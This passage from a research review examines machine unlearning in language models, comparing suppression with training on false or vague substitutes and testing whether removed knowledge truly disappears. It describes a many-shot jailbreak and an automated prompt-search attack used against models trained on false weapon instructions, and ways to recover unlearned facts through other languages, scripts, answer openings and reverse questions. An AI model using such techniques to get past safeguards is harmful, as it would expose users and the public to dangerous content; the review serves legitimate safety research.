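Setting a belief through the prompt is still a poor way to make a model unlearn something. The training deliberately keeps the model's normal behavior when the tag is empty or missing, so anyone who controls the prompt can get the old answer by leaving the claim out.

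### Traces of what the model trained on

Document training changes the weights, so the user can't simply switch it off, but it can leave evidence of what the developer did. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random web texts through models from before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens.

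Although the web texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, the differences reflected it. When the researchers converted the differences into words for a model trained on false baking advice, they got "Culinary". When they added the differences back into the model's activations as it wrote, it answered a request for a joke with something like a baking manual.

They studied 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had trained on synthetic documents. An investigating agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-5, saw this information and could send five prompts to the models. It identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. For identifying specific details, the first agent received high grades on 30% of models and the second on 1%.

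Someone could therefore discover which subject a developer had tried to replace through unlearning. The technique compares the model with an earlier version, which need not be the most recent one. It worked about as well when the researchers used the base model from before chat training, which developers of open models often publish.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. All the documents concern one subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. When they removed this part of the activations, three models got worse at predicting the synthetic documents, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary web text.

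This also suggests mixing in unrelated text as a remedy. Adding a tenth as much web text as synthetic text weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts, no agent's average grade was higher than the one for naming the general subject. However, the model may learn the claim less well, an effect that was strongest in Llama 3.2 1B. Slocum and colleagues used equal amounts in their own training, partly because a model trained without web text tended to bring up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations.

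### Replacing dangerous instructions

Wang and colleagues propose unlearning as one use for synthetic documents. If a model has learned false instructions for making a weapon, attackers who get past its refusals will obtain something useless. The topics they tested were a poison, an illegal drug, an incendiary weapon and a break-in at a high-security laboratory.

After training on false documents about these topics, the models still refused direct requests. The researchers then used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to overcome refusals, containing 400 examples of harmful requests and compliant replies. The trained models complied but almost always gave the false instructions. One reply described an incendiary weapon made mainly of orange juice and baking soda.

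The training also made the models somewhat easier to misuse. An attack that searches automatically for effective prompts worked on them but not on the original model, though the instructions the trained models then gave were always false. Their score on a general test of refusing harmful requests fell from 0.96 to 0.90.

The models that had learned false instructions for the poison and the drug scored no lower on college chemistry questions. This is good for students, but it means the training replaced particular instructions rather than the chemistry behind them, so a user might still get the model to help find the mistakes. Wang and colleagues raise similar concerns, asking whether attackers could check one answer against another and whether a model with access to tools could still help them.

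They also advise caution about using the technique in widely deployed models, partly because models might come to distrust what people tell them. If a developer does use it, they recommend telling the model it was trained this way, without necessarily saying which claims are false. In their tests, a similar warning only slightly weakened belief in the false claims, so telling the model needn't defeat the purpose of the training.

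### What could replace a field of knowledge?

Dangerous instructions are still specific enough for a developer to write a false version of them, but it is much less clear what should replace a concept, a skill or a whole science.

Eldan and Russinovich had doubts about non-fiction not only because it has few distinctive terms, but also because it often conveys ideas, concepts and cultural perspectives. They were unsure whether their technique could remove these.

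Replacing words may not be enough to remove knowledge of a field like economics, because a concept lies in the relationships between words, and renaming one word leaves those relationships intact. If a developer changes "price" to "tally" throughout a textbook, the new text still explains that the tally rises when a product becomes scarce. A model trained on it will make much the same predictions as before.

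A false substitute would have to change the relationship between scarcity and price, for instance by claiming that prices fall when products become scarce. But this contradicts much other text, including news stories about shortages, so it resembles the false law of gravity more than the false news events. The claims within a field also depend on one another, so they will contradict each other if the developer changes them separately. Keeping them consistent would require someone to invent an alternative economics.

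The amount of text could also be a problem. At 40,000 documents per topic, a field with 1,000 topics would need 40 million, although related topics could probably share some. Slocum and colleagues say their experiments don't cover large, interconnected systems of belief.

A skill is even harder to replace, because there is no single statement to reverse. The obvious substitute for good programming is bad programming, but many kinds of program use the same basic steps, so training a model to write faulty code for one purpose could easily make its other code worse.

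A generic prediction avoids some of these problems, because a model without specialist knowledge would answer like a layperson rather than an expert in a false science. A developer could find out what such a model would say by training one on data that leaves out the field.

### False biology in late training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents connected with biological threats from the training data and then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One filtered model scored 33.9% on four-option questions about the subject, compared with 43.6% for a model trained on the unfiltered data. The filtered model scored only one point lower on a test of general knowledge.

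The researchers then tested whether false documents would work better than leaving the subject out. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite 24,453 biology documents in two ways. A "weakly" corrupted version replaced important numbers, names and technical terms with wrong or invented ones, but still looked plausible to a non-expert. A "strongly" corrupted version replaced the sensitive content with constant references to school-level cell biology, and was meant to be somewhat nonsensical. The researchers mixed the rewritten documents into the last phase of training, which used 50 billion tokens.

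Training on false documents gave disappointing results. When the researchers later trained the models on accurate material, those previously trained on false documents seemed to learn it slightly more slowly, at least on multiple-choice questions. On the other tests the false documents didn't help, and they often raised the models' scores on the subject they were meant to corrupt.

False biology can't teach a model correct biology, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language and better at guessing the right option. Guessing did help on their test, where the model trained on everything correctly answered 73% of the questions they considered open to shortcuts but only 43% of the others.

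They also suspect that the documents failed to create coherent false beliefs, because Claude rewrote each one separately. One document might give a bacterium a false property that another contradicts. A universe context is meant to prevent this inconsistency. The amount of text may have mattered too, since Wang and colleagues usually used more documents for a single subject than this collection had for a whole field.

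The experiment doesn't show whether false documents can replace a field that a model already knows, because these models had trained on filtered data and had little accurate knowledge to overwrite. At best, the documents could have made the models more resistant to learning the field later. A fairer test would start with a model that knows the field and train it on documents that all describe the same false version of that field. No published experiment seems to have done this.

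O'Brien and colleagues also tried something closer to replacing a skill, training two 1.7-billion-parameter models on replies that complied incompetently with harmful requests. This gave little protection against jailbreaks. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text, worked much better on the same models. The researchers think many harmful replies depend more on willingness to comply than on precise knowledge. If so, the result may not apply to technical skills. They also caution against assuming it extends to large models.

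The most promising recent result for a whole field came from suppressing knowledge of medicine, without training on a false version of it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated gradient ascent on medical text with ordinary pretraining on data that excluded the subject. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, the resulting 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much later training on such papers as a model trained on filtered data without gradient ascent.

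## What substitution costs

A developer who has the text to be forgotten can start suppressing it straight away. Substitution also needs replacement text, which a language model usually has to write before training begins.

### Data and computing time

Both approaches take far less compute than retraining. For the Harry Potter novels, Eldan and Russinovich used 3.1 million tokens of text. Their abstract puts the fine-tuning at "about 1 GPU hour", but their introduction describes roughly 30 minutes on four GPUs, which is two GPU-hours. Neither figure seems to include training the reinforced model, the copy that they trained further on the books. That training made three passes over the text and the final training made two, so at the same speed it would add about three GPU-hours. The total of five would be about one part in 37,000 of the 184,000 GPU-hours used to pretrain Llama-2-7B. The paper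 gives no separate cost for using GPT-4 on the dictionary of names.

Xu and colleagues used about 1.15 million input tokens and 0.31 million output tokens to write and check ReLearn's vague answers for KnowUnDo. The input is probably larger because each request repeats the instructions, the question and the old answer. Writing the data and training on it took 240 minutes with a single GPU. The writing cost only 42 cents, but the researchers still list data synthesis as a limitation because it may not scale well. Each additional fact needs several rewordings of its question and a new reply to each.

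The training itself takes about as long as suppression. Ye and colleagues timed seven methods on RTX 4090 graphics cards, making the model forget one person at a time. The two suppression methods, gradient ascent and NPO, took about 8 and 15 minutes. Plain training on false passages took 10 minutes, and AltPO, which raises the probability of false answers while lowering that of the old one, took 11. Refusal training took only 2 minutes. Ordinary DPO was much slower, at 30 minutes with false passages and 37 with refusals. They attribute the slower time with refusals to setting up a second copy of the model for reference and to the larger dataset of paired examples. These times don't appear to include writing the data.

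Ye and colleagues argue that suppression and refusal training don't require calling a language model to prepare data. This is true of suppression when the developer already has the text, but less so on RWKU, the benchmark of famous people they used. There, Jin and colleagues had the model write the descriptions for suppression, the questions for refusal training, and the false descriptions for substitution. In this setting, substitution takes extra work mainly because the false passages must be made consistent with one another.

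The amount of text also varies widely between kinds of substitute. Synthetic document fine-tuning typically uses 40,000 documents for one subject, far more text than a few false answers per question.

Handling many requests at once can be harder than the time per person suggests. When Jin and colleagues tried to remove a model's knowledge of 10 to 50 people at once, neither NPO nor DPO with false descriptions completed the unlearning. Gradient ascent began to make the model collapse at 30 people, and refusal training was the most stable. A company with thousands of deletion requests therefore can't assume it can process them in one batch.

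### Damage to other knowledge

A more serious cost is the loss of knowledge that the model should keep. In May 2026, Ye and colleagues proposed a measure of this called retain cost:

retain cost = (accuracy lost on the retain set) / (accuracy lost on the forget set).

A method would score 0 if it removed only the unwanted knowledge, and 1 if it damaged the unwanted and protected knowledge equally. A score above 1 means that the training damaged the protected knowledge more than the unwanted knowledge.

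The tests used Llama 3 (8B) and Mistral 7B, an open model of similar size from the French company Mistral. All the methods used LoRA. The retain set contains questions about subjects related to the targets. The accuracies in the table are for Llama 3.

| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Retain cost, Llama 3 | Retain cost, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.923 | 0.921 | – | – |
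| Gradient ascent | 0.468 | 0.793 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| NPO | 0.351 | 0.731 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Refusal training | 0.517 | 0.741 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| AltPO | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| DPO with false passages | 0.368 | 0.410 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Plain training on false passages | 0.624 | 0.532 | 1.30 | 1.60 |

All three methods that use false substitutes harm both models more than suppression and refusal training do. Plain training on false passages did the most harm. After it, Llama 3 answered questions about the people it was meant to forget more accurately than questions about related subjects. The two sets aren't equally difficult, though, because only the forget set includes adversarial prompts.

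Retain cost doesn't adjust for how much each method removed. Removing the last facts may harm other knowledge more than removing the first, and AltPO removed the most. A comparison at equal levels of forgetting would be fairer, and Jin and colleagues' original experiments include one. They trained all the weights of Llama 3, using either gradient ascent on descriptions of the targets or DPO with false descriptions. Both methods lowered the forget score from 79.6 to 41.9. The score on neighboring knowledge fell from 90.7 to 79.0 with gradient ascent and to 55.2 with DPO. These scores imply retain costs of 0.31 and 0.94, close to the 0.28 and 0.92 that Ye and colleagues found.

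The two studies aren't fully independent, because the later one built on the earlier one's code and data. But the earlier one trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and its results on Phi-3, a smaller model, follow the same pattern, with implied costs of 0.27 for gradient ascent and 0.72 for DPO.

The damage seems to depend on how aggressively the developer trains the model. When Jin and colleagues used LoRA on Llama 3, DPO with false descriptions lowered the forget score only to 69.5 and the neighbor score to 85.6. NPO, a suppression method, produced almost the same scores. So under light training, false substitutes were hardly worse than suppression, but both methods left most of the knowledge in place.

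### Substitutes that contradict one another

Ye and colleagues suspected that contradictions among the false passages, which they call knowledge conflict, caused part of the damage. Developers usually train on many passages about each person to make the forgetting robust, and a model that writes each passage separately can easily invent different facts about the person each time.

Some conflicts are explicit, as one passage might say that Stephen King was born in Beijing and another that he was born in London. Other conflicts are implicit: no two passages directly contradict each other, but they can't all be true. For instance, if a developer changes King's father in one passage and his grandfather in another, the resulting family may be impossible. Implicit conflicts are harder to find because someone has to compare several passages and work out what follows from them.

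To look for conflicts, the researchers compared the weight changes that different passages call for. Let g(x) be the gradient of the loss on passage x, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A small training step of size η on x changes the loss on another passage x′ by approximately

−η · g(x) · g(x′).

If the dot product of the two gradients is positive, learning one passage makes the other more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. The researchers divided the dot product by the lengths of the gradients to get the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1.

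For true passages about the same person, fewer than 10% of pairs had a negative similarity, compared with nearly half for false passages written without constraints.

The way the researchers measured the gradients may exaggerate this contrast. LoRA starts with one of its matrices set to zero, which makes the first gradients uninformative, so they trained the model for 100 steps on other false passages before measuring. When a model has just learned falsehoods about somebody, training on any true passage about that person moves it back towards the same facts, which would make the true passages' gradients seem more alike than usual.

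They then built a set of false passages without conflicts:

1. They extract facts such as birth date, birthplace, education and family from a description of the person.
2. A language model changes these facts under constraints that keep them compatible. If the new birthplace is Beijing, the new country has to be China.
3. The model writes 500 varied passages based on this one false profile. A program searches each passage for anything that departs from the profile, and the model rewrites those that fail.

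With these passages, the average similarity rose to 0.694 and almost no pairs were negative. Some of that rise may reflect repetition, because 500 passages based on one short profile will have a lot in common. The search in the third step matches text patterns, so it can catch a wrong birthplace but probably not a contradiction that takes reasoning to notice. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that keeping less structured knowledge consistent remains difficult.

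To see whether consistency reduced the damage, they trained Llama 3 on mixtures of the two kinds of passage. They don't report the losses in retain accuracy for the mixtures, but these can be calculated from the original model's accuracies of 0.923 and 0.921. The last column is the score on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions.

| Share of consistent passages | Forget set | Retain set | Retain cost | TriviaQA |
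|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.80 | 0.475 |
| 25% | 0.479 | 0.562 | 0.81 | 0.484 |
| 50% | 0.502 | 0.577 | 0.82 | 0.476 |
| 75% | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.77 | 0.482 |
| 90% | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.69 | 0.478 |
| 100% | 0.376 | 0.566 | 0.65 | 0.441 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that even a small share of conflicting passages spoils the unlearning, since accuracy on the forget set stays around 0.50 until they are all gone. This is true of forgetting, but the damage to retain-set performance shrinks more gradually, starting at 75%, with most of the improvement by 90%. Removing the last conflicting passages made the model forget much more, but it also lost another seven points on the retain set and had its lowest TriviaQA score. The researchers used one fixed random seed, so some smaller differences may be noise.

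Consistent passages therefore help, but a retain cost of 0.65 is still more than twice that of gradient ascent. The settings may matter more than the contradictions. The 0% row uses the same kind of passages as the plain training in the first table, but its retain cost is 0.80 instead of 1.30. The paper doesn't explain this difference of 0.50, which is over three times the improvement from removing every contradiction.

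AltPO is another reason to doubt that contradictions explain most of the damage. It trains on several false answers to each question, which conflict explicitly under Ye and colleagues' definition whenever they give different facts. Yet AltPO lowered retain performance less than half as much as plain training on false passages did, and slightly less than training on fully consistent false passages did. AltPO differs in other ways too, but its results show that contradictory substitutes aren't always the most damaging.

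Developers face a trade-off because varied substitute answers keep a model from confidently repeating one falsehood but also push its weights in different directions. Nobody seems to have tested how much of AltPO's loss of performance on retained data comes from disagreement among its substitute answers.

### Hallucination on unrelated subjects

Ye and colleagues expected, by analogy with over-refusal, that training a model on false answers would make it invent things about subjects unrelated to the forget set. They call this effect hallucination spillover and measured it with HaluEval, a large collection of user queries and ChatGPT replies in which human annotators labeled the hallucinations. The table shows the share of results without hallucination.

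| Method | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.819 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.657 | 0.772 |
| NPO | 0.662 | 0.795 |
| Refusal training | 0.851 | 0.764 |
| AltPO | 0.454 | 0.566 |
| DPO with false passages | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Plain training on false passages | 0.382 | 0.706 |

On Llama 3, plain training on false passages raised the hallucination rate from about 29% to 62%, and AltPO raised it to 55%. Suppression raised it by only about five points. Refusal training seemed to make the model more truthful, but the researchers suspect this was because the model refused too often and its refusals contained no false claims.

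The ranking was different on Mistral, where plain training on false passages raised the hallucination rate by only 11 points, about the same as DPO with refusals (10 points). However, plain training also removed less of the target knowledge than any other method.

The paper also divides each drop in the HaluEval score by the accuracy lost on the forget set, and calls the result hallucination cost. Two of the printed ratios for Llama 3 don't match the printed drops, which give 1.09 rather than 1.235 for plain training on false passages, and 0.47 rather than 0.499 for DPO with false passages. The correction doesn't affect the conclusion, but the drops are more reliable than the ratios.

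It is less clear that a habit of making things up explains the whole effect. Ye and colleagues define spillover as a rise in the probability that the model departs from the correct answer on unrelated subjects. A model that had forgotten the correct answer would also meet this definition. They say that spillover differs from ordinary forgetting because the model invents content, but their definition doesn't separate the two, and they give few details about how they scored the unlearned models on HaluEval.

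Some other results suggest that more than general damage is involved. Across the mixtures of false passages, Llama 3's accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed between 0.623 and 0.634. Jin and colleagues had earlier trained all of the same model's weights using DPO with false descriptions. Its MMLU score fell only from 65.7 to 64.1, but its TriviaQA score fell from 53.5 to 25.8. After gradient ascent with the same amount of forgetting, the TriviaQA score was still 52.5. So after DPO the model could still pick out correct answers from a list but was much worse at producing them, which is consistent with a tendency to make up answers. Jin and colleagues too thought that rewarding the model for fabricating facts about the targets encouraged hallucination. On Phi-3, DPO left the TriviaQA score unchanged, but it was only 15.1 before training.

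An older experiment, on factual recall rather than unlearning, found similar damage. In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 5,000 factual questions from 20 fields, then tested it on 2,000 others. With correct training answers, it got 28.75% of the new questions exactly right. They then replaced each training answer with one from another question about the same kind of property, so that a question about someone's military service might have the answer "United States Marine Corps" instead of "Royal Navy". After this training, the model got 10.75% right.

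This probably overstates the danger for unlearning. The false answers covered every field in the test, so the training contained no signal that the model should be truthful about anything. A model trained on false answers about only one person can in principle learn to give false answers only about that person.

Yuan and colleagues also report results that suggest falsehoods do more harm when they contradict what a model knows. They put ten sample questions and answers in the prompt of the larger LLaMA-65B, without changing its weights. With correct answers, it got 52.45% of the test questions right. Accuracy fell to 42.90% when the samples gave false answers to questions it had previously got wrong, and to 26.60% when they contradicted facts it knew. False answers in unlearning always contradict something the model knows, so they resemble the more harmful kind. However, examples in a prompt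 may not have the same effect as training, since false samples barely affected LLaMA-7B, which fine-tuning on false answers had badly damaged.

Fine-tuning on even true facts can do some harm if the model hasn't already learned them. In another experiment, LLaMA-7B answered 33.00% of the test questions correctly after fine-tuning on facts it had already learned, but 27.55% after fine-tuning on facts it hadn't. False answers may therefore harm a model both because they are new to it and because they contradict what it has learned.

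Ye and colleagues think hallucination spillover is harder to repair than over-refusal, which developers can partly correct by fine-tuning on unrelated questions. This is plausible, because model developers work hard for small improvements in truthfulness. But they report no attempt to repair the spillover, for instance by mixing true answers about other subjects into the training data. They also give no HaluEval results for the consistent passages, so it's unknown whether removing the contradictions would reduce the hallucinations.

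### Why other studies found less damage

The papers that proposed the methods report very different results. Mekala and colleagues found that AltPO didn't reduce the model's utility on TOFU at all. Xu and colleagues found that vague answers preserved much more knowledge than suppression did. Their forgetting and retention rates on KnowUnDo imply a retain cost of about 0.28 for ReLearn and 0.55 for NPO with the ordinary retain loss. These rates depend on the key entities in each answer, so they aren't directly comparable with the RWKU figures, but they reverse the ranking of suppression and substitution.

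The most obvious difference is that TOFU and KnowUnDo use invented authors, while RWKU uses famous people. RWKU's retain set is designed to cover subjects connected with the targets, while TOFU's mostly covers other invented authors, who have little to do with the ones being removed. KnowUnDo is in between, and ReLearn retained less on it than on TOFU.

Retain data may matter just as much. AltPO and ReLearn both normally include a retain loss, but Ye and colleagues describe none for any method, because RWKU provides no retain data for training. Jin and colleagues considered this more realistic. A retain set is usually tiny compared with everything a model knows, and a badly chosen one could skew the results. But without a retain loss, AltPO is missing part of its original design. TOFU has the opposite problem, since a model can train on the same questions that later test its retention. A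 real developer would probably have some useful retain data, but not a complete list of what the model should keep.

It isn't clear that either side gave the competing methods their best settings. Ye and colleagues used the same LoRA configuration for all methods unless otherwise noted, and don't describe tuning them separately. Most of the models that Xu and colleagues trained with suppression produced gibberish. On RWKU, suppression did far less damage to the retain set, which suggests that its poor results against ReLearn were partly due to harsh settings. The unexplained gap between 1.30 and 0.80 suggests that false passages can do much better or worse depending on the training run.

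The studies also measured different things. Under retain cost, any wrong answer about a target counts as a success, even a string of punctuation. Ye and colleagues didn't report the fluency of these answers, so a method could have a low retain cost even if the model produces nonsense whenever someone asks about the removed person. Neither Mekala and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues used a test designed to detect hallucination on unrelated subjects. AltPO's utility score does include questions about real authors and general facts, so a loss as large as the one on Llama 3 should have shown up there. The ReLearn paper tested general abilities only with MMLU and school mathematics, and scores on tests like MMLU barely changed even when other signs of hallucination were severe.

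The comparison by Ye and colleagues also includes no vague answers, so it is evidence against false substitutes rather than against substitution in general. Vague answers should suffer less from both problems they identified. The statements that an author "can be reached through official channels" and "can be reached by electronic correspondence" can both be true, and neither teaches the model a specific false fact. But training on vague answers might make the model evasive about people it should describe precisely. ReLearn lost about a quarter of the knowledge it should have kept on KnowUnDo, which is consistent with that effect but could also be ordinary forgetting. Testing vague answers on RWKU, with HaluEval and a count of evasive replies to unrelated questions, would help show whether they reduce the two problems and whether they make the model evasive.

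## Whether the old knowledge is gone

Damage to other knowledge is easier to accept if the old knowledge is really gone. But a model that gives the substitute when someone asks may still hold the old fact. Suppose a developer has trained a model to say that the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the invented author in TOFU, is a florist instead of a civil engineer. The old fact could now be in one of three states:

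- It is erased if the weights no longer contain any information about it.
- It is outcompeted if the model still holds it but ranks "florist" above "engineer" however someone asks.
- It is hidden if "florist" wins only on questions like those in the training data, and "engineer" still wins elsewhere.

Deeb and Roger (2024) give an exact definition of erasure in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Let Y be the true answer to a question, treated as random, and let U(θ) be the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone if and only if the mutual information I(U(θ), Y) is zero, so that studying the weights would reveal nothing about the answer. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights should look the same, apart from the randomness of training. The definition covers only facts that are practically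 impossible to guess.

By this standard, a false answer can't erase a fact with only two possible values. If the answer must be 1948 or 1949 and the developer trains the model to say 1949, anyone who knows the method can infer that the truth is 1948. With 100 equally likely answers, the false one rules out only itself, which reveals about 0.01 of the 6.6 bits needed to identify the true one. A vague answer reveals nothing if the developer would have written the same one whatever the fact was. Suppressing the true answer can also reveal it, because the answer stands out if it becomes less likely than it would be in a model that had never learned it.

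The three states predict different results when someone tests the model:

| Test | Erased | Outcompeted | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | Substitute or a guess | Substitute, with the old fact close behind | Old fact |
| Another language | Substitute or a guess | Substitute, with the old fact close behind | Old fact |
| Reverse question or inference | Old fact only if other knowledge implies it | Sometimes the old fact | Usually the old fact |
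| Further training on other facts | Old fact doesn't return | Old fact may return | Old fact returns quickly |

These tests can show that a fact is still there but can't prove that it is gone, because an untried prompt or training run might still recover it. A fact can also be partly erased or partly hidden, and in one model some facts may be erased while others are only hidden.

### Can a loss remove a fact it never mentions?

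One argument is that substitution must leave the original fact intact, because the training loss, −log p(ã|q), contains the substitute ã but not the old answer, so nothing in it trains the model to discard what it has stored. Sun and colleagues similarly say that such methods add false connections and leave the true ones in place. The usual reply is that probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of "florist" must lower the probabilities of the alternatives, including "engineer".

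The reply is correct, but it only covers the probability of "engineer" at that point in that answer. Training also lowers that probability less strongly once "florist" is nearly certain, so the true answer can remain much more likely than every wrong answer except "florist".

But the original argument claims too much, as a very simple memory shows. Let the memory be a matrix W, and let each wording of a question be a vector k of length 1. The memory returns Wk, which for the trained wording is v, the old answer. Training towards a substitute s with a squared-error loss eventually changes the matrix to

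W + (s − v)kᵀ,

so the memory now returns s. If it had stored the fact only under k, no trace of v remains, even though the loss never mentioned v.

Now take another wording, k′, that also used to return v. Its output becomes

(1 − c)v + cs,

where c is the cosine similarity between k and k′. If c is 0.8, the output is mostly the substitute, with some of the old answer mixed in. If c is 0.1, it is almost entirely the old answer. The same training can therefore erase, outcompete or hide a fact, depending on how many ways there are to reach it and how similar they are to the trained wording.

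A language model is far more complicated than this example, but I think the example raises the right question, which is how far the effects of training extend. Including the old answer in the loss doesn't settle that. Gradient ascent does include it, but like training on substitute text, it acts only on the probability of an output in a particular context.

### New wordings

*K-Bench* (2026), an unlearning benchmark, notes that methods which change a model's weights assume its answers to held-out questions are enough to show what it still knows. The Harry Potter model that Eldan and Russinovich released in 2023 shows why this assumption is risky. They trained it on substitute predictions for prose, and its score for completing passages fell sharply. But when Lynch and colleagues gave it trivia questions, it did slightly better than the original Llama 2 on those needing a short answer and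 only a little worse on those with two options.

They also trained probes on the model's internal activations to pick out the correct option. On easy questions, the probes were as accurate with the unlearned model as with the original. Much of the knowledge therefore seems to remain in the model, though one kind of prompt no longer brings it out. As a side effect, the training reduced the model's familiarity with related subjects, including English mythology and the production of the films.

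*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities that this model gave to true and false answers about Harry Potter. The true answers had become less likely but were still clearly more likely than the false ones, as we would expect if the facts had been outcompeted. However, a model retrained without the novels would also prefer many of the true answers, because it would have read about Harry Potter elsewhere. The result is therefore strong evidence that the model had not forgotten the whole subject, but weaker evidence that it remembered the books themselves.

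The evidence is more favorable for training on vague answers. Xu and colleagues trained ReLearn only on new versions of each question, so all its results measure forgetting on wordings outside the training data. On KnowUnDo, it counted as having forgotten 88% of the private facts. But the test questions asked directly about the same facts, and the four training variants of each question had already covered many of the ways to ask it. Adversarial prompts modestly raised the Harry Potter model's familiarity score, but they didn't weaken ReLearn's forgetting.

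A harder test is to give the model the beginning of the old answer and see whether it completes it correctly. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* did this after suppression, when the model had mostly stopped giving the full names of TOFU authors in response to questions. Each opening repeated the author's birthplace and birth date and broke off just before the name. The model completed these openings correctly about 90% of the time. Suppression had mostly made the standard phrasing unlikely and left the names fairly intact.

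The researchers then repeated the suppression with questions that GPT-4o had paraphrased into varied forms. After 25 training steps, the model completed 30% of the openings correctly, and at later checkpoints it completed none. This supports varying the questions, as ReLearn does. But ReLearn's vague answers never contain openings like "can be contacted via email at", so the same test could reveal whether a model trained with ReLearn still has the old knowledge.

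### Other languages

In an early cross-language test, Schwarzschild and colleagues found in 2024 that the Harry Potter model could answer questions correctly in Russian when it appeared to have forgotten the answers in English. They give examples but no overall success rate.

They say that Lynch and colleagues observed the same thing, but those results tend to suggest the opposite. Lynch and colleagues translated their prompts into Spanish and Russian and asked the unlearned model to continue them. Its familiarity score stayed below the original model's in both languages, which they took as a sign that the forgetting had carried over. They also warned that Llama 2 was weak in both languages, so the test had less knowledge to detect.

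The two results may be compatible. One comes from answering questions and the other from continuing passages, and even in English the model had kept far more of its ability to answer questions than to continue passages. The Russian answers show that the model still had the knowledge, but the change of language may not be the only reason it could give them.

A much larger test appeared in September 2026, though it covered only suppression and related methods. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, built a benchmark of 174 combinations of language and script. They taught facts to three families of models in one language and then removed those facts in the same language. To make the methods comparable, they stopped each one once it had removed at least 95% of what the model had gained in that language. Removal is 0% when the correct answer is as likely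 as before unlearning, and 100% when it is as likely as in a model that never learned the facts.

| Method | Same language | Question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 91% | 82% | 49% |
| GradDiff | 100% | 96% | 111% | 26% |
| RMU | 100% | 91% | 64% | 75% |

SimNPO is a variant of NPO, GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain loss, and RMU disrupts the model's activations. The averages are fairly high when only the question changes language, but individual languages vary widely. With RMU, only 18% of the other languages reached 90% removal. The hardest were mostly languages with little training text, but Russian and Chinese were also difficult.

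GradDiff's 111% means it made the correct answers less likely than if the model had never learned them. The percentages in this column are also shares of a small gain, since fine-tuning had raised the probability of a correct answer by only 0.09 on average when both question and answer were in another language, compared with 0.82 in the original language.

A fact unlearned in one script can still be retrieved in another. In one example, Skow and colleagues trained a model to unlearn a fact about an invented author using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet. The probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 in that alphabet, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question appeared in the usual Hindi script.

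Skow and colleagues found that unlearning in every language did more damage to facts the model should keep. They recommend unlearning in a few languages, chosen because the effects should spread to the others. Substitution would also require writing and checking more replacement text for each additional language.

This benchmark did not test any substitution methods. The best multilingual result for substitution comes from Liu and colleagues, whose model trained on twenty substitute names protected the facts almost equally well in English, Spanish and French. This is encouraging, but all three languages use the same alphabet and have plenty of training text. Skow and colleagues' results suggest that other languages would be a harder test.

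### Reverse questions and inference

Someone can also reach a fact without asking for it directly. If a model has unlearned the capital of a country, they can ask which country that city is the capital of. If it has unlearned who directed a film, they can ask for the director's home country, which requires the model to identify the director first.

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, test both routes using linked facts from Wikidata, a public database. Their benchmark also includes reworded questions. The models train only on direct questions, so the others show how far the forgetting spreads. The score is one minus the word overlap with the correct answer, so higher means more forgetting. The last column is the word overlap on facts the model should keep. These are the results for Llama 3 (8B):

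| Method | Direct | Reworded | Reverse | Inference | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| NPO | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| UL-DPO | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| WISE | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| NEDS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

NPO and NEDS are suppression methods. NEDS, which Dahal and colleagues propose, also trains on neighboring facts to protect them. The benchmark includes no method that trains on vague answers or substitute documents. The closest methods to substitution are UL-DPO, which trains the model to prefer an alternative response over the old one, and the two editing methods, AlphaEdit and WISE. The model trained with UL-DPO refused 11% of the time here and 50% of the time when the researchers used Mistral 7B, so UL-DPO may be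 closer to refusal training than to training on false answers.

With NPO, UL-DPO and AlphaEdit, forgetting carried over well to new wordings but much less well to reverse questions. NPO raised the score by 0.56 on direct questions and only 0.11 on reverse ones. UL-DPO, which gives the model an alternative, raised it by about the same amount on direct questions and by 0.27 on reverse ones. Neither approach has a consistent advantage, since on Mistral the reverse score rose more with NPO (0.37) than with UL-DPO (0.23).

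Liu and colleagues' averaging method would probably do poorly on reverse questions too, because it can't replace a name at the end of a sentence.

The perfect scores for NEDS only mean that the outputs shared no words with the correct answers, so gibberish would get the same score.

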